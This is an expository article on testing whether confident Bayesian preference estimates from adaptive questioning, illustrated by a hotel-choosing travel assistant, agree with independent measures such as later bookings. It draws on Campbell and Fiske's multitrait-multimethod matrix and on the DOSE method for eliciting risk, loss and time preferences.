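# Checking confident preference estimates against independent ways of measuring the same person's preferences

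## What a confident preference estimate is, and why it needs an outside check

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions and drawing inferences from the answers. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long done this with surveys and choice experiments. Recommender systems and conversational assistants now do it automatically, and many choose each question based on the answers so far. The result is a preference estimate, which is a system's model of what one user prefers, usually a probability distribution over possible descriptions of that user's tastes. The distribution tends to narrow as answers come in, and "confident" here means only that it is narrow. A confident estimate can still be wrong, and one way to check it is to see whether it predicts what the same person chooses elsewhere, for instance in a booking that nobody prompted.

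### A travel assistant and its twelve questions

In this invented example, a travel assistant asks a traveller twelve times to choose between two hotel rooms, one cheap and facing a busy road, the other quiet and more expensive. The hotels and prices change each time. She chooses the quiet room nine times and the cheap room three times, and the assistant estimates with near certainty that quiet matters more to her than price.

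The assistant needs a utility function, a rule that scores every option, with higher scores for options the person wants more. For hotel rooms, the score might be the room's quietness times the traveller's weight on quiet, minus its price times her weight on price. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for flights. It multiplies departure time, duration, number of stops and price by the user's weight on each, and adds up the results. It also assumes, as most such systems do, that the user's weights stay constant from the first round to the last.

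The system does not know the user's weights, so it assigns a probability to each candidate set of weights. The prior is the distribution before an answer, and the posterior is the distribution after it. To get from one to the other, the system uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a user with given weights would give that answer. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a flight assistant of this kind. It starts with 624 possible users, all equally likely, and revises their probabilities after each of five choices.

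Bayes's rule governs the revision. With θ for one candidate set of weights and y for the answer, it reads:

P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) × P(θ) / P(y)

The term P(y) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the candidates, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of traveller. A quiet-first traveller picks the quiet room 80% of the time, and a price-first traveller picks it 20% of the time. Before the first question, the assistant gives each kind a probability of 0.5. The traveller picks the quiet room, and the probability that she is quiet-first becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Each choice of the quiet room, including the first, multiplies the odds that she is quiet-first by four, and each choice of the cheap room divides them by four. After nine quiet choices and three cheap ones, the odds have been multiplied by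 four a net six times, so they are 4,096 to 1, or a probability of about 99.98%.

Entropy, H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. An even split between two candidates has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.72 bits after the traveller's first answer and about 0.003 bits after the twelfth. In practice, posterior concentration means this fall in entropy.

Entropy also gives a way to choose questions. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that the system predicts from asking question q:

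EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(y | q) × H(after answer y)

The sum runs over the possible answers. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the illustration, either answer to the first question leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so asking it removes 0.28 bits. A question that both kinds of traveller would answer the same way removes no uncertainty.

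Everything on the right-hand side comes from the system's own model, including P(y | q), the forecast of what the user will answer. The quantity is therefore a prediction of how much the system will learn if its model is right. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data.

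Recent systems use these measures to pick questions and to decide when to stop. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose which questions to ask a simulated user about films. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an investment adviser that stops asking questions once the entropy of its portfolio ranking has stayed low and stable for several turns and further checks have confirmed the recommendation. *VISTA* (2026) picks questions based on what they would reveal about a user's answers to other target items, which is closer to testing a prediction, but its stopping rule still relies on the model's own forecast of how much information is left to gain.

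### Three ways for the estimate to narrow

The simplest explanation of the nine-to-three score is that the assistant has learned a real preference for quiet, which the traveller had before the conversation began and will still have next month. A traveller who puts quiet first should pick the quiet room in about ten of the twelve questions, and this traveller picked it in nine.

The same score can come from a wrong model. Suppose that noise does not bother her at all, but she takes a higher price as a sign of a cleaner room. In all twelve questions the quiet room also cost more, so her choices look exactly like those of someone who prefers quiet. None of the assistant's candidates describes someone who judges quality by price. This is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters describes how the user really chooses. The posterior still narrows onto whichever candidate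 fits her choices best, because Bayes's rule can only divide probability among the candidates the assistant has.

Choosing questions by expected information gain can make this harder to notice. Asking the traveller to choose between a quiet, cheap room and a noisy, expensive one would reveal the problem at once. But under the assistant's model, both kinds of traveller take the quiet, cheap room, so the question has an expected gain of zero and the assistant never asks it. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found in a simulated preference task that adaptive questions could lead to worse predictions than random ones when the model was wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate measure for picking experiments that would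 detect a failure of the model, which suggests that the usual measure does not.

The remaining possibility is steering, where the questioning itself moved the traveller towards the estimate. She may have arrived with no view about noise and begun to care only after several questions about busy roads, even if nobody intended this. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) show on a small scale that people often have no answer ready. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or a technical explanation when they were unsure. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any non-empty written answer as a preference and did not check later whether it lasted, so the study shows that dialogue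 can produce an answer where there was none, but not how firm that answer is. A shopper may welcome this help, but it makes the estimate harder to judge, because part of what the system measured did not exist before the questioning began.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a recommender trained for long-run results has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A system that chooses questions only to maximise expected information gain has no such incentive, because its model treats the preference as fixed. For the same reason, it cannot detect a shift that it causes by accident.

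All three travellers chose the quiet room nine times out of twelve, so each gets odds of 4,096 to 1 and an entropy of 0.003 bits. The entropies match because entropy depends only on the posterior, which depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the answers. If the steered traveller picked the cheap room in her first three questions and the quiet room in the next nine, that order would be a clue to a human reader that her preference had changed, but multiplying the likelihoods gives the same posterior in any order. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat indifference to the order of the evidence as one of the marks of a correct Bayesian reasoner, which is right as long as the preference stays the same.

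### Why more questions from the same session are a weak test

A common way to test a predictive model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. The assistant could do this with three further room choices from the same conversation. This would catch some failures, such as a traveller who clicked at random or a model with so many parameters that it had memorised her answers.

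Testing the estimate on held-out questions would not separate the three travellers. These questions have the same format, so the traveller who reads price as quality picks the more expensive room again, and the assistant counts another correct prediction. They are also asked on the same occasion, so a passing mood, or a wish to look consistent after twelve answers, carries over. And if the questioning has already changed a traveller's preferences, the held-out answers will reflect the changed preferences.

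This kind of test is much stronger with simulated users, and most of the published evidence comes from them. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) have a language model answer questions from a written profile, then compare the profile that the questioner reconstructs with the original. The original profile is fixed, so the questions cannot change it. Tiwari and colleagues gave their simulated investors hidden weights, so they could see that two simplified versions of their system had produced "incorrectly concentrated weight distributions", meaning confident estimates of the wrong weights. Nobody has a record of the true weights for a human user, and Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

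### Three checks from outside the session

Three terms from measurement theory help describe what a check can establish. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes, so well-calibrated predictions made with 80% probability come true about 80% of the time.

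Calibration matters here because nobody can observe a preference weight directly, so a check has to use predicted choices. The assistant is 99.98% sure that the traveller is quiet-first, but under its own model a quiet-first traveller still takes the cheap, noisy room one time in five. A single booking of a noisy room is therefore weak evidence against the estimate. If she chose the noisy room in half of her next twenty comparable bookings, the assistant would clearly have been more confident than accurate.

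**Later unprompted choices.** A month later the traveller books a hotel by herself, with her own money. The format and occasion are new, and no question precedes the choice. It shares with the session only the traveller and any lasting effect the session had on her. This separation is easily lost. If the booking site sorts hotels by the assistant's estimate, quiet rooms come up first, and the estimate helps cause the behaviour that is supposed to test it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes this kind of feedback loop in commercial recommenders. Other factors also affect real bookings, such as an employer who pays or a town with one free room, and these can make a choice differ from the estimate even when the estimate is right.

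Another check uses a different question format. Someone asks the traveller to rate the importance of quiet from 1 to 5, or to name the most she would add to the bill for it, instead of offering her pairs of rooms. These questions avoid the link between quiet and high price that misled the assistant. But if she answers them on the same day, the occasion, her memory of her earlier answers and any influence from the session can still affect what she says.

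Qiu and colleagues ran something close to this check with 500 people. Each participant rated their preferences for four features of a flight, then chose among three flights in each of five rounds, with instructions to stay consistent with their ratings. Participants whose choices matched their ratings in at least four rounds supplied only 40.4% of the data. Random picking would put under 5% of people in that group, so the ratings and choices are clearly related, but the agreement is low given that participants completed both tasks within minutes and were trying to be consistent. Some of the mismatch may come from the fixed scoring rule the researchers used to work out which flight matched the ratings, since a poor rule could also lower the agreement.

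Their study also found that language models with no special training predicted the human users fairly well after a single round and then did not improve. The researchers attributed this to tastes that most people share, such as a preference for cheaper flights. A correct prediction may therefore reflect knowledge of travellers in general and very little knowledge of the individual user.

In a delayed retest, the assistant asks the same twelve questions six weeks later. Moods have passed by then and memory has faded, so if a preference lasted only as long as the conversation, the answers should change. But because the format and wording are the same, the traveller who reads price as quality will give the same misleading answers again, and her result would be reliable but invalid.

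None of the three checks by itself can show whether the session has permanently changed someone's preferences. A traveller who began to care about quiet during the first conversation, and still does, will pass all three. To detect such a change, a researcher needs a measurement from before the questioning or a comparison group of people who weren't questioned.

### Four views of a failed prediction

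If the traveller's unprompted bookings keep going to the noisy rooms, people who agree on all the arithmetic above can still disagree about what has happened. One view is that an estimate becomes trustworthy by agreeing with the results of methods that share little with its own. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave this view its classic form with a matrix of traits and methods. On this view, the assistant's 99.98% never meant much without such agreement. Defenders of sharper estimates reply that a well-built model with well-chosen questions has averaged out much of the noise, and that a handful of bookings, often shaped by budget and availability, is the poorer measurement. Others hold that people build many of their preferences while answering. If so, the traveller may have had no settled taste for quiet, and the interview and the booking page may each have produced its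 own answer. A fourth group would go by the bookings, because they think the thing worth predicting is what people do when nobody is asking.

Evidence can narrow these differences by showing whether more confident estimates predict better outside the session, and how much agreement to expect given that people often disagree with their own earlier answers. It can also show whether questioning people changes the later choices used as the check, which would make even a successful prediction ambiguous. If a wrong model, a passing influence and random noise produce different patterns of disagreement, a failed prediction can show what went wrong.

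## Why an estimate should agree across independent methods

Any test score reflects both the trait being tested and the procedure used to test it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, built a theory of validation on this observation, and psychologists still use it. They called every test a "trait-method unit" because it combines a trait, such as a child's honesty, with a procedure, such as collecting ratings from classmates, that could also be used to measure something quite different. Both the trait and the procedure make people's scores differ in systematic ways. Method variance is the share of those differences that comes from the procedure. In a measure of honesty, method variance is error, and repeating the same test does not average it out.

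In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated .63, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. He thought the true correlation must be lower and attributed the excess to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that his figures alone could not prove this, because a high correlation within one method may come from the method or from a real link between the traits. Only a study with several traits and several methods can separate the two explanations.

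They argue more broadly that a single procedure can never establish what it measures, because countless explanations fit its results. They compared it to looking into an Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal through a peephole. A viewer using one eye from a fixed position cannot tell which of many differently shaped rooms she is seeing, but a second viewpoint rules out most of them. The travel assistant's twelve questions gave it only one viewpoint, so it could not tell the three travellers apart. A second channel, such as a traveller's unprompted bookings, provides another. This channel can help even if it is no more accurate than the dialogue, as long as it goes wrong in different ways, so that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

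In his retrospective *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) gave temperature as the ideal case of measuring one thing by several methods. Physicists have about twenty ways to measure it, they understand why each one works, and the results agree closely. Fiske wrote that psychologists have no comparable theory of their methods, so for now they have to try several and see whether the results match.

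Independence comes in degrees, which is why Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Asking the traveller the same twelve questions again a minute later would test almost only reliability. Comparing her answers to the odd-numbered questions with her answers to the even-numbered ones is slightly closer to a test of validity, because the hotels differ. Comparing her answers with a rating form is closer, and comparing them with the bookings she makes by herself months later is closer still. The same level of agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from the bookings.

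### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it, a researcher measures several traits in the same people, using several methods for each trait, and correlates every score with every other. The resulting table is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske illustrated it with invented data on three traits and three methods. Each person has nine scores, which gives 36 correlations between different scores. Nine of these pair the same trait across two methods, and they called these validity values. Another nine pair different traits within one method, and the remaining eighteen pair different traits across two methods. The table also includes the reliability of each score.

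They set four criteria:

- The validity values should be clearly above zero, and large enough to justify further work. This is convergent validity.
- Each validity value should be higher than the correlations between either of its two scores and other traits measured by the other method.
- Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
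- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If A goes with B more closely than with C under one method, it should do so under the others.

All but the first concern discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure agrees less well with things it is not meant to measure.

In the invented data, traits A and B correlate .51 when both are measured by the first method, but only .22 when A is measured by the first method and B by the second. The people and the traits are the same, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the drop reflects method variance. Every validity value in the table is higher than the correlations between scores that share neither a trait nor a method. Only the first method's scores have validity values that also exceed their correlations with other traits measured by the same method, and only to some degree.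 Campbell and Fiske thought this was probably typical of real data.

A validity value, the correlation between two methods' scores for the same trait, should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske reported that published measures often failed this test, though they admitted it may look too easy to be worth checking. The comparison still works when two methods are not fully independent. A bias that both methods share raises all the correlations between them, including the validity values, so the size of a validity value alone means little, but the gap between the validity values and the other correlations remains. Campbell and Fiske thought this relative validity was perhaps all that researchers could hope for in practice.

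### How real measures have fared

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected made the measures look poor. In 1934, for example, Kelley and Krey studied schoolchildren's traits through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. For the four traits that did best, the correlations between the two methods were .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16 for school drive. Within the peer ratings, different traits correlated between .63 and .78. The pupils seem to have rated their general impression of each child rather than four separate traits.

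The word-association test was also very unreliable, with reliabilities between .28 and .42, so its scores could not correlate strongly with anything. But noise does not explain the whole result. Peer-rated poise correlated more with the test's honesty score (.16) than with its poise score (.10), although the poise score was more reliable. That difference could be chance, but if both methods had measured poise, the correlation between the two poise scores should have been clearly higher.

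A measure can also fail by agreeing too closely with measures of other things. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated only .23 to .31 with each other, and at least as well with parts of the alertness test. The scores gave no evidence of a separate social ability. Similarly, a travel assistant's score for "preference for quiet" might measure income instead, because travellers with more money book quiet rooms, but also larger rooms and rooms with a view.

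Campbell and Fiske found better data in an assessment of 124 trainee clinical psychologists. The trainees rated themselves and three teammates they had lived with for six days. On the best of the 22 traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated between .31 and .46. The ratings did not cleanly separate even these traits. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were, higher than the agreement on either trait alone. Campbell and Fiske considered results like these typical of the best that personality ratings could then offer. Nearly forty years later, Fiske still doubted that the published matrices were improving.

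Recent work on conversational systems shows the same weakness. *Beyond Scales and Essays* compared questionnaires, short essays and chatbot interviews as measures of personality in 189 people, using software to infer traits from the essays and interviews. The inferred scores agreed well with the questionnaires but distinguished less well between traits. The chatbot scores still helped predict how people rated their own health and job performance. The study suggests that a conversational assistant's estimates could agree well with a questionnaire but distinguish poorly between different preferences.

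*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to simulated users, which are language models playing assigned characters, rather than to real people. In 360 tests on its main dataset, two ways of scoring the same trait had a correlation clearly above zero 99% of the time. That correlation was higher than those between scores that shared neither trait nor method in 79% of tests, and higher than those between different traits scored the same way in 71%. Only 68% of tests met all three criteria, so checking only for agreement would have missed most of the failures.

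### From traits and tests to preferences and channels

For user preferences, the traits are preference dimensions, such as how much a traveller cares about quiet or a low price, and the methods are elicitation channels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asks 200 travellers how much quiet matters to them and, separately, how much a low price matters. A researcher later works out the same two scores from the hotels each traveller books on their own.

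| Pair of scores | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet by dialogue, quiet by bookings | The preference | .40 |
| Quiet by dialogue, price by dialogue | The channel | .55 |
| Quiet by dialogue, price by bookings | Neither | .35 |

With 200 travellers, a correlation of .40 is well above zero, so the two channels agree about quiet and the measure has some convergent validity. The .40 is only slightly higher than the .35, and each correlation has a standard error of about .06, so the gap could easily be chance. The researcher would also have to check one more pair that shares neither preference nor channel, price measured by dialogue against quiet measured by bookings.

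The comparison within the dialogue fails because what a traveller tells the assistant about quiet predicts what she will tell it about price (.55) better than it predicts how quiet a room she will book (.40). These figures cannot be used to test the pattern of relations between preferences, because a pattern needs at least three preferences, and two have only one correlation between them in each set of scores.

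The dialogue predicts behaviour, but hardly any better for quiet than for price, which a developer who saw only the .40 would miss. One possible reason for the .55 is that some travellers tell the assistant that everything matters to them and others say that little does. The .35 needs a different explanation, because nobody is answering questions when they book. Perhaps some people take more trouble over hotels in general, so they express firm opinions in conversation and also search long enough to find a cheaper room. In that case the assistant has measured how much trouble people take over hotels and mislabelled it as a particular preference.

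Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods in a matrix to be completely independent wherever possible. Where that was impossible, they advised researchers to vary the setting, the observers and the scoring method. Two clearly different methods are enough to show that a measure converges with another. Discriminant validity can never be fully established, because a researcher who shows that a score for quiet is distinct from a score for price still hasn't shown that it is distinct from income, age or anything else left unmeasured.

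The full design also requires a score for every trait from every method, and Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives this as a reason why researchers have not used the design more. For example, if every hotel in a town serves breakfast, booking records there cannot show how much anyone cares about breakfast. Fiske advised particular caution when only one method can measure a construct, because the construct may not exist apart from the method. That caution applies to a preference that appears only when an assistant asks about it.

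Campbell and Fiske gave three possible reasons why two methods might disagree completely. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing, so that people respond to the particulars of each test. The last possibility is compatible with the view that people build many of their preferences while answering. Campbell and Fiske thought it could lead to a better concept, and did not treat it as a reason to give up on a test.

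### Checking the estimate for one person

A matrix correlates scores across many people, so it can show whether dialogue is a good way to measure how much travellers care about quiet. It cannot confirm the 99.98% that the assistant reached for one woman, because a dialogue that works well on average may still be badly wrong about her. Correlations also don't depend on the overall level of the scores. If the assistant overstated every traveller's interest in quiet by the same amount, the correlation with bookings would still be .40, but its predictions for each traveller would be off.

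For a single user, the nearest equivalent of a validity value is successful prediction. The assistant forms its estimate from the dialogue, and the researcher counts how many of the user's choices it predicts in a channel separate from the dialogue. This count needs a discriminant check even more than a correlation does, because the assistant can succeed just by predicting popular choices. Most people avoid a room above a nightclub, so the assistant can predict that this traveller will too without knowing anything about her. A taste that everyone shares doesn't affect a correlation across many people, because it raises every score equally, but it counts in full toward the success rate for one person. Qiu and colleagues gave the same explanation for the early success of their untrained language models.

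Agreeable answering causes a different kind of false agreement, mainly between channels that both consist of questions. Someone who tends to say yes will tell the assistant that quiet is important and also give it 5 out of 5 on a rating form. Her answers match but reveal nothing about her taste in rooms. A 1986 review by Schmitt and Stults in *Methodology Review* describes two attempts to remove such tendencies from ratings. When Schriesheim removed the effect of leniency, agreement between measures of the same trait fell only slightly, and the measures met the discriminant criteria considerably more often. When Holzbach removed the overall impression from supervisors' ratings of six aspects of job performance, the average correlation between the aspects fell from .62 to .12. Schmitt and Stults were cautious about both results because the technique treats the entire general impression as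 bias, and some employees may really be good at everything.

The own-versus-other comparison adapts the logic of discriminant validity to a single user. An estimate of a traveller's preferences should predict her own choices better than it predicts other users' choices. Suppose it predicts 74% of her bookings and 71% of other users' bookings in comparable situations. The estimate captures little that is specific to her, because it works almost as well for other users.

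The reverse comparison, which tests how well other users' estimates predict this traveller's bookings, is also useful. Campbell and Fiske likewise compared each validity value with both its row and its column. The traveller may be easy to predict, perhaps because she nearly always takes the cheapest room. Her own estimate would then predict her bookings better than it predicts other people's, but so would almost anyone else's estimate.

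With 100 bookings, a success rate of 74% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a three-point gap for one traveller could easily be chance. Averaged over thousands of users, the same gap would be real but small, though it could still include some useful personal knowledge. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 bookings most people want the same room, and in those bookings the estimate is right 75% of the time for anybody. In the other 20, where tastes differ, it is right for 70% of her choices and 55% of other people's. The totals are again 74% and 71%. The estimate is clearly informative about her, but only for one booking in five, and a researcher would see this only by reporting those 20 bookings separately.

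Passing the comparison shows that the estimate captures something about this traveller, but not that it captures a preference for quiet. The estimate for the traveller who reads price as quality could easily pass, because it reflects a habit that sets her apart from other people, even though it mislabels that habit as a preference for quiet. Catching that error requires bookings in which quiet and a high price do not go together.

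### Objections to the 1959 rules

The criteria are informal, and critics soon objected to this. Campbell and Fiske offered no measure of how far a matrix meets them, so two researchers can look at the same table and reach different verdicts. They had defended the informality by arguing that psychologists should be improving their tests, not grading them as if they were finished. Later researchers commonly averaged each kind of correlation to get a numerical comparison. Schmitt and Stults give an example from a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters judged four aspects of performance. Ratings of different aspects by different raters correlated .29 on average. The average was .42 when different raters judged the same aspect, and .52 when the same rater judged different aspects. Sharing a rater therefore added .23 to the average correlation, while sharing an aspect added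 only .13.

Unequal reliability is a more serious objection. Campbell and Fiske warned about it, but their criteria don't adjust for it. Suppose each traveller in the hotel illustration answered a dozen questions about each preference but made only three bookings. Chance would affect the booking scores much more than the dialogue scores, which would lower the .40 and the .35, since both involve bookings, but not the .55. The dialogue could fail the comparison of .40 with .55 mainly because there were so few bookings. The comparison of .40 with .35 is safer, as long as three bookings measure quiet about as reliably as they measure price. Researchers can correct correlations for unreliable measures, but the correction has its own problems.

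The criteria also rest on assumptions that Campbell and Fiske did not spell out. Critics cited by Schmitt and Stults say the criteria assume that a method affects every trait equally, that the methods share no bias, and that traits and methods are unrelated. All three assumptions are doubtful for users of an assistant. For example, people who care a great deal about price may also answer an assistant's questions most carefully.

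Latent-variable models are the usual reply to these objections. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model infers from several answers. In the standard version, each answer is a sum of three parts:

answer = a × trait + b × method + random error

The model uses all the correlations at once to estimate the weights a and b, which measure the influence of trait and method. Random error has its own term, so an unreliable measure is no longer mistaken for one that measures something different. The model can also allow methods to be related to each other, so one of the hidden assumptions can be tested.

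Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the version of these models closest to the original idea, with a factor for every trait and every method, often fails to reach a solution. Sometimes it gives an impossible answer, such as a negative variance, even on simulated data designed to suit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict what method effects can look like, and experts disagree on which to use. Some applied researchers have gone back to the 1959 rules, and others have stopped using the matrix.

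In a paper accepted in October 2025, Marsh and colleagues propose a framework that keeps the old comparisons and improves the numbers that go into them. It uses several questionnaire items for each combination of trait and method, and a model to estimate the correlations with random error removed. It then tests each comparison formally, with a standard error for every difference. They present the framework as a companion to the more elaborate models and do not claim that it replaces them.

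They tried it on data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, covering five traits, such as enjoyment and achievement, in each of five school subjects. In one example, students' confidence in their mathematics ability correlated .51 with their confidence in physics. It correlated only .20 with how useful they thought physics would be, and .35 with how useful they thought mathematics would be. The correlation for the same trait in two subjects was .31 higher than for different traits in different subjects, and .16 higher than for different traits in the same subject. Across the whole table, these differences averaged .28 and .04, and for mathematics the smaller one disappeared.

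So the comparison within one method can be hard to pass even after a model has removed random error, and failing it is not enough reason to reject a measure. The data demonstrate the statistics more than they test independent channels, because the "methods" were school subjects and every trait except achievement was measured with the same kind of questionnaire. An assistant's developer would also struggle to supply the several indicators per cell that the framework needs, since most users make too few bookings.

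Marsh and colleagues also object to treating every difference between methods as error. In their data, the differences between mathematics and physics are part of what a researcher wants to know. Campbell and Fiske had similarly remarked that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait another tester wants to measure. Some differences between the traveller's channels may also be informative. If she talks to the assistant about holidays but mostly books hotels for work, she may want quiet on holiday and a low price on work trips, and both channels could be right.

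## The case for trusting a sharper estimate

A traveller's answers and her bookings may disagree because she wants different things on different trips, or because both are noisy. People misread questions, click the wrong button and waver when two options are about equally good. Each question also takes time and patience, so a survey can't ask hundreds of them. Researchers who build adaptive methods start from these two problems. They hold that people do have preferences to find, that ordinary methods measure them with a lot of error, and that a well-chosen series of questions can measure them more accurately. On this view, much of the disagreement between answers and bookings is error that better questions would remove.

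The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If the random errors in two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose a dialogue and a booking record each have a reliability of .50 (an invented figure). Even if both measured exactly the same taste, they would correlate at only .50. An observed correlation of .40, as in the earlier hotel illustration, would then mean that the tastes they measure correlate at .80, so a researcher who looked only at the .40 would greatly underestimate the agreement.

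### How DOSE questions a person

*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), a method for measuring people's attitudes to risk, loss and delay in a few minutes. DOSE starts with a model of choice. In the model for risk and loss, a gain of x dollars has the value x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^ρ. The number ρ describes the person's attitude to risk. Someone with ρ below 1 prefers a sure $5 to a coin toss for $10. The number λ is the weight on losses. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them, and a person with λ below 1 is loss tolerant.

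A third number, μ, describes how consistently the person chooses. The probability that she picks option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(V(A) − V(B))))

where V is the average value of an option's possible payoffs. When μ is zero she picks at random, and as μ rises her mistakes become rarer. At any level of μ above zero, she is most likely to make a mistake when the two options are close in value.

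For the prior, the researchers treated every combination of the three numbers within wide limits as equally likely, with λ, for example, running from 0 to 4.6. The program then searches a set of simple questions for the one with the highest expected information gain. Each question offers a choice between a coin toss and a sure amount, such as a toss to win $7 or lose $4 versus a sure $0. After each answer, the program updates the probabilities with Bayes's rule and uses them to pick the next question, stopping after ten.

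Simpler adaptive methods cut the range of possible values after every answer. If a person's first answer is a mistake, these methods permanently rule out her true value. DOSE only makes the true value less likely, so later answers can restore it. Suppose, for example, that λ is either 1 or 2, and that ρ and μ both equal 1. Someone with λ = 1 accepts a coin toss to win $6 or lose $5 in 62% of cases, and someone with λ = 2 accepts it in 12%. If a person with λ = 2 accepts by mistake, the odds move to about 5 to 1 in favour of λ = 1. If she then refuses four equally informative gambles, the odds move to nearly 6 to 1 in favour of λ = 2.

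Researchers can also reanalyse the answers later with a different formula or prior. A poor initial model may lead to less useful questions, but it need not determine the final estimate.

Evgeniou, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, developed a closely related method for measuring attitudes to risk and delay. It too allows for errors in people's answers, and it also uses the spread of preferences across the population. If nearly everyone is fairly patient, a few impatient answers from one person are more likely to be mistakes, so a method of this kind moves her estimate towards everyone else's. This should reduce error on average, but it also means that a narrow posterior partly reflects information about other people, which makes the own-versus-other comparison more important.

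### Twice as accurate in simulation

Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on data from two laboratory experiments in which 120 students had each answered the same 140 questions about gambles. They fed each student's answers to DOSE in the order it selected, and treated the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth. After 20 questions, DOSE was off by about 12% on average, compared with 21% to 22% when the questions came in random order. Matching DOSE's accuracy took about 50 questions in random order. Because the people, the format and the number of questions were the same in both conditions, this is clean evidence that choosing questions well reduces error. However, the test measured error only against an estimate from a larger set of the same kind of question.

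The researchers compared DOSE with two other methods on 10,000 simulated people with known preferences. The first, the multiple price list, shows a person the same gamble next to a rising series of sure amounts. The row where she switches to the sure amount indicates what the gamble is worth to her. The second, a lottery menu, asks her to pick her favourite from six gambles. DOSE's estimates of risk and loss aversion were off by 15% on average with 20 questions and by 21% with ten. The price lists were off by 36% to 37%, and the lottery menu, which measures only risk aversion, was off by 35%. DOSE also ranked people more accurately. Its 20-question estimates of risk aversion had a rank correlation of .79 with the true values, compared with .45 for price lists and .28 for the menu. A 2024 version, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*,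 still reports that DOSE is about twice as accurate as established methods.

The simulated people chose by the same formula that DOSE uses to interpret answers, so these figures show how well DOSE recovers preferences when that formula correctly describes how people choose. When the researchers ran DOSE with a different utility curve from the one the simulated people followed, the rank correlation for risk aversion fell only to .75. That was a mild test, because both curves are smooth and the simulated people still made mistakes in the way DOSE assumes.

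When the researchers used a more flexible model, with separate curves for gains and losses, the average error in loss aversion after 20 questions rose from 14% to 63%. Very small true values inflate that percentage, but the error was still 36% without the tenth of simulated people who had them. Some of DOSE's precision therefore comes from assuming that gains and losses follow the same curve. The researchers' survey data gave this assumption some support, since the two curves were similar on average, but they differed considerably for many individuals.

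### The same people six months later

In spring 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave DOSE to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, and 1,465 of them repeated the survey that autumn. Participants earned $9 on average, depending partly on their choices. YouGov's software could not calculate each next question during the survey, so the researchers worked out the possible sequences of questions in advance. Ten questions covered risk and loss. Another ten offered a choice between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one up to 90 days away. These were used to estimate each person's monthly discount factor, the share of its value that a payment keeps for each month of delay. The median was .90.

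The survey also included price lists for risk and for delay, and a task in which people decide how much to put into a risky project. Chapman and colleagues report these correlations between people's results in spring and autumn:

| Preference | DOSE | Price lists | Risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | .45 | .29 and .26 | .33 |
| Loss aversion | .40 | not measured | not measured |
| Patience | .47 | .28 and .20 | not measured |

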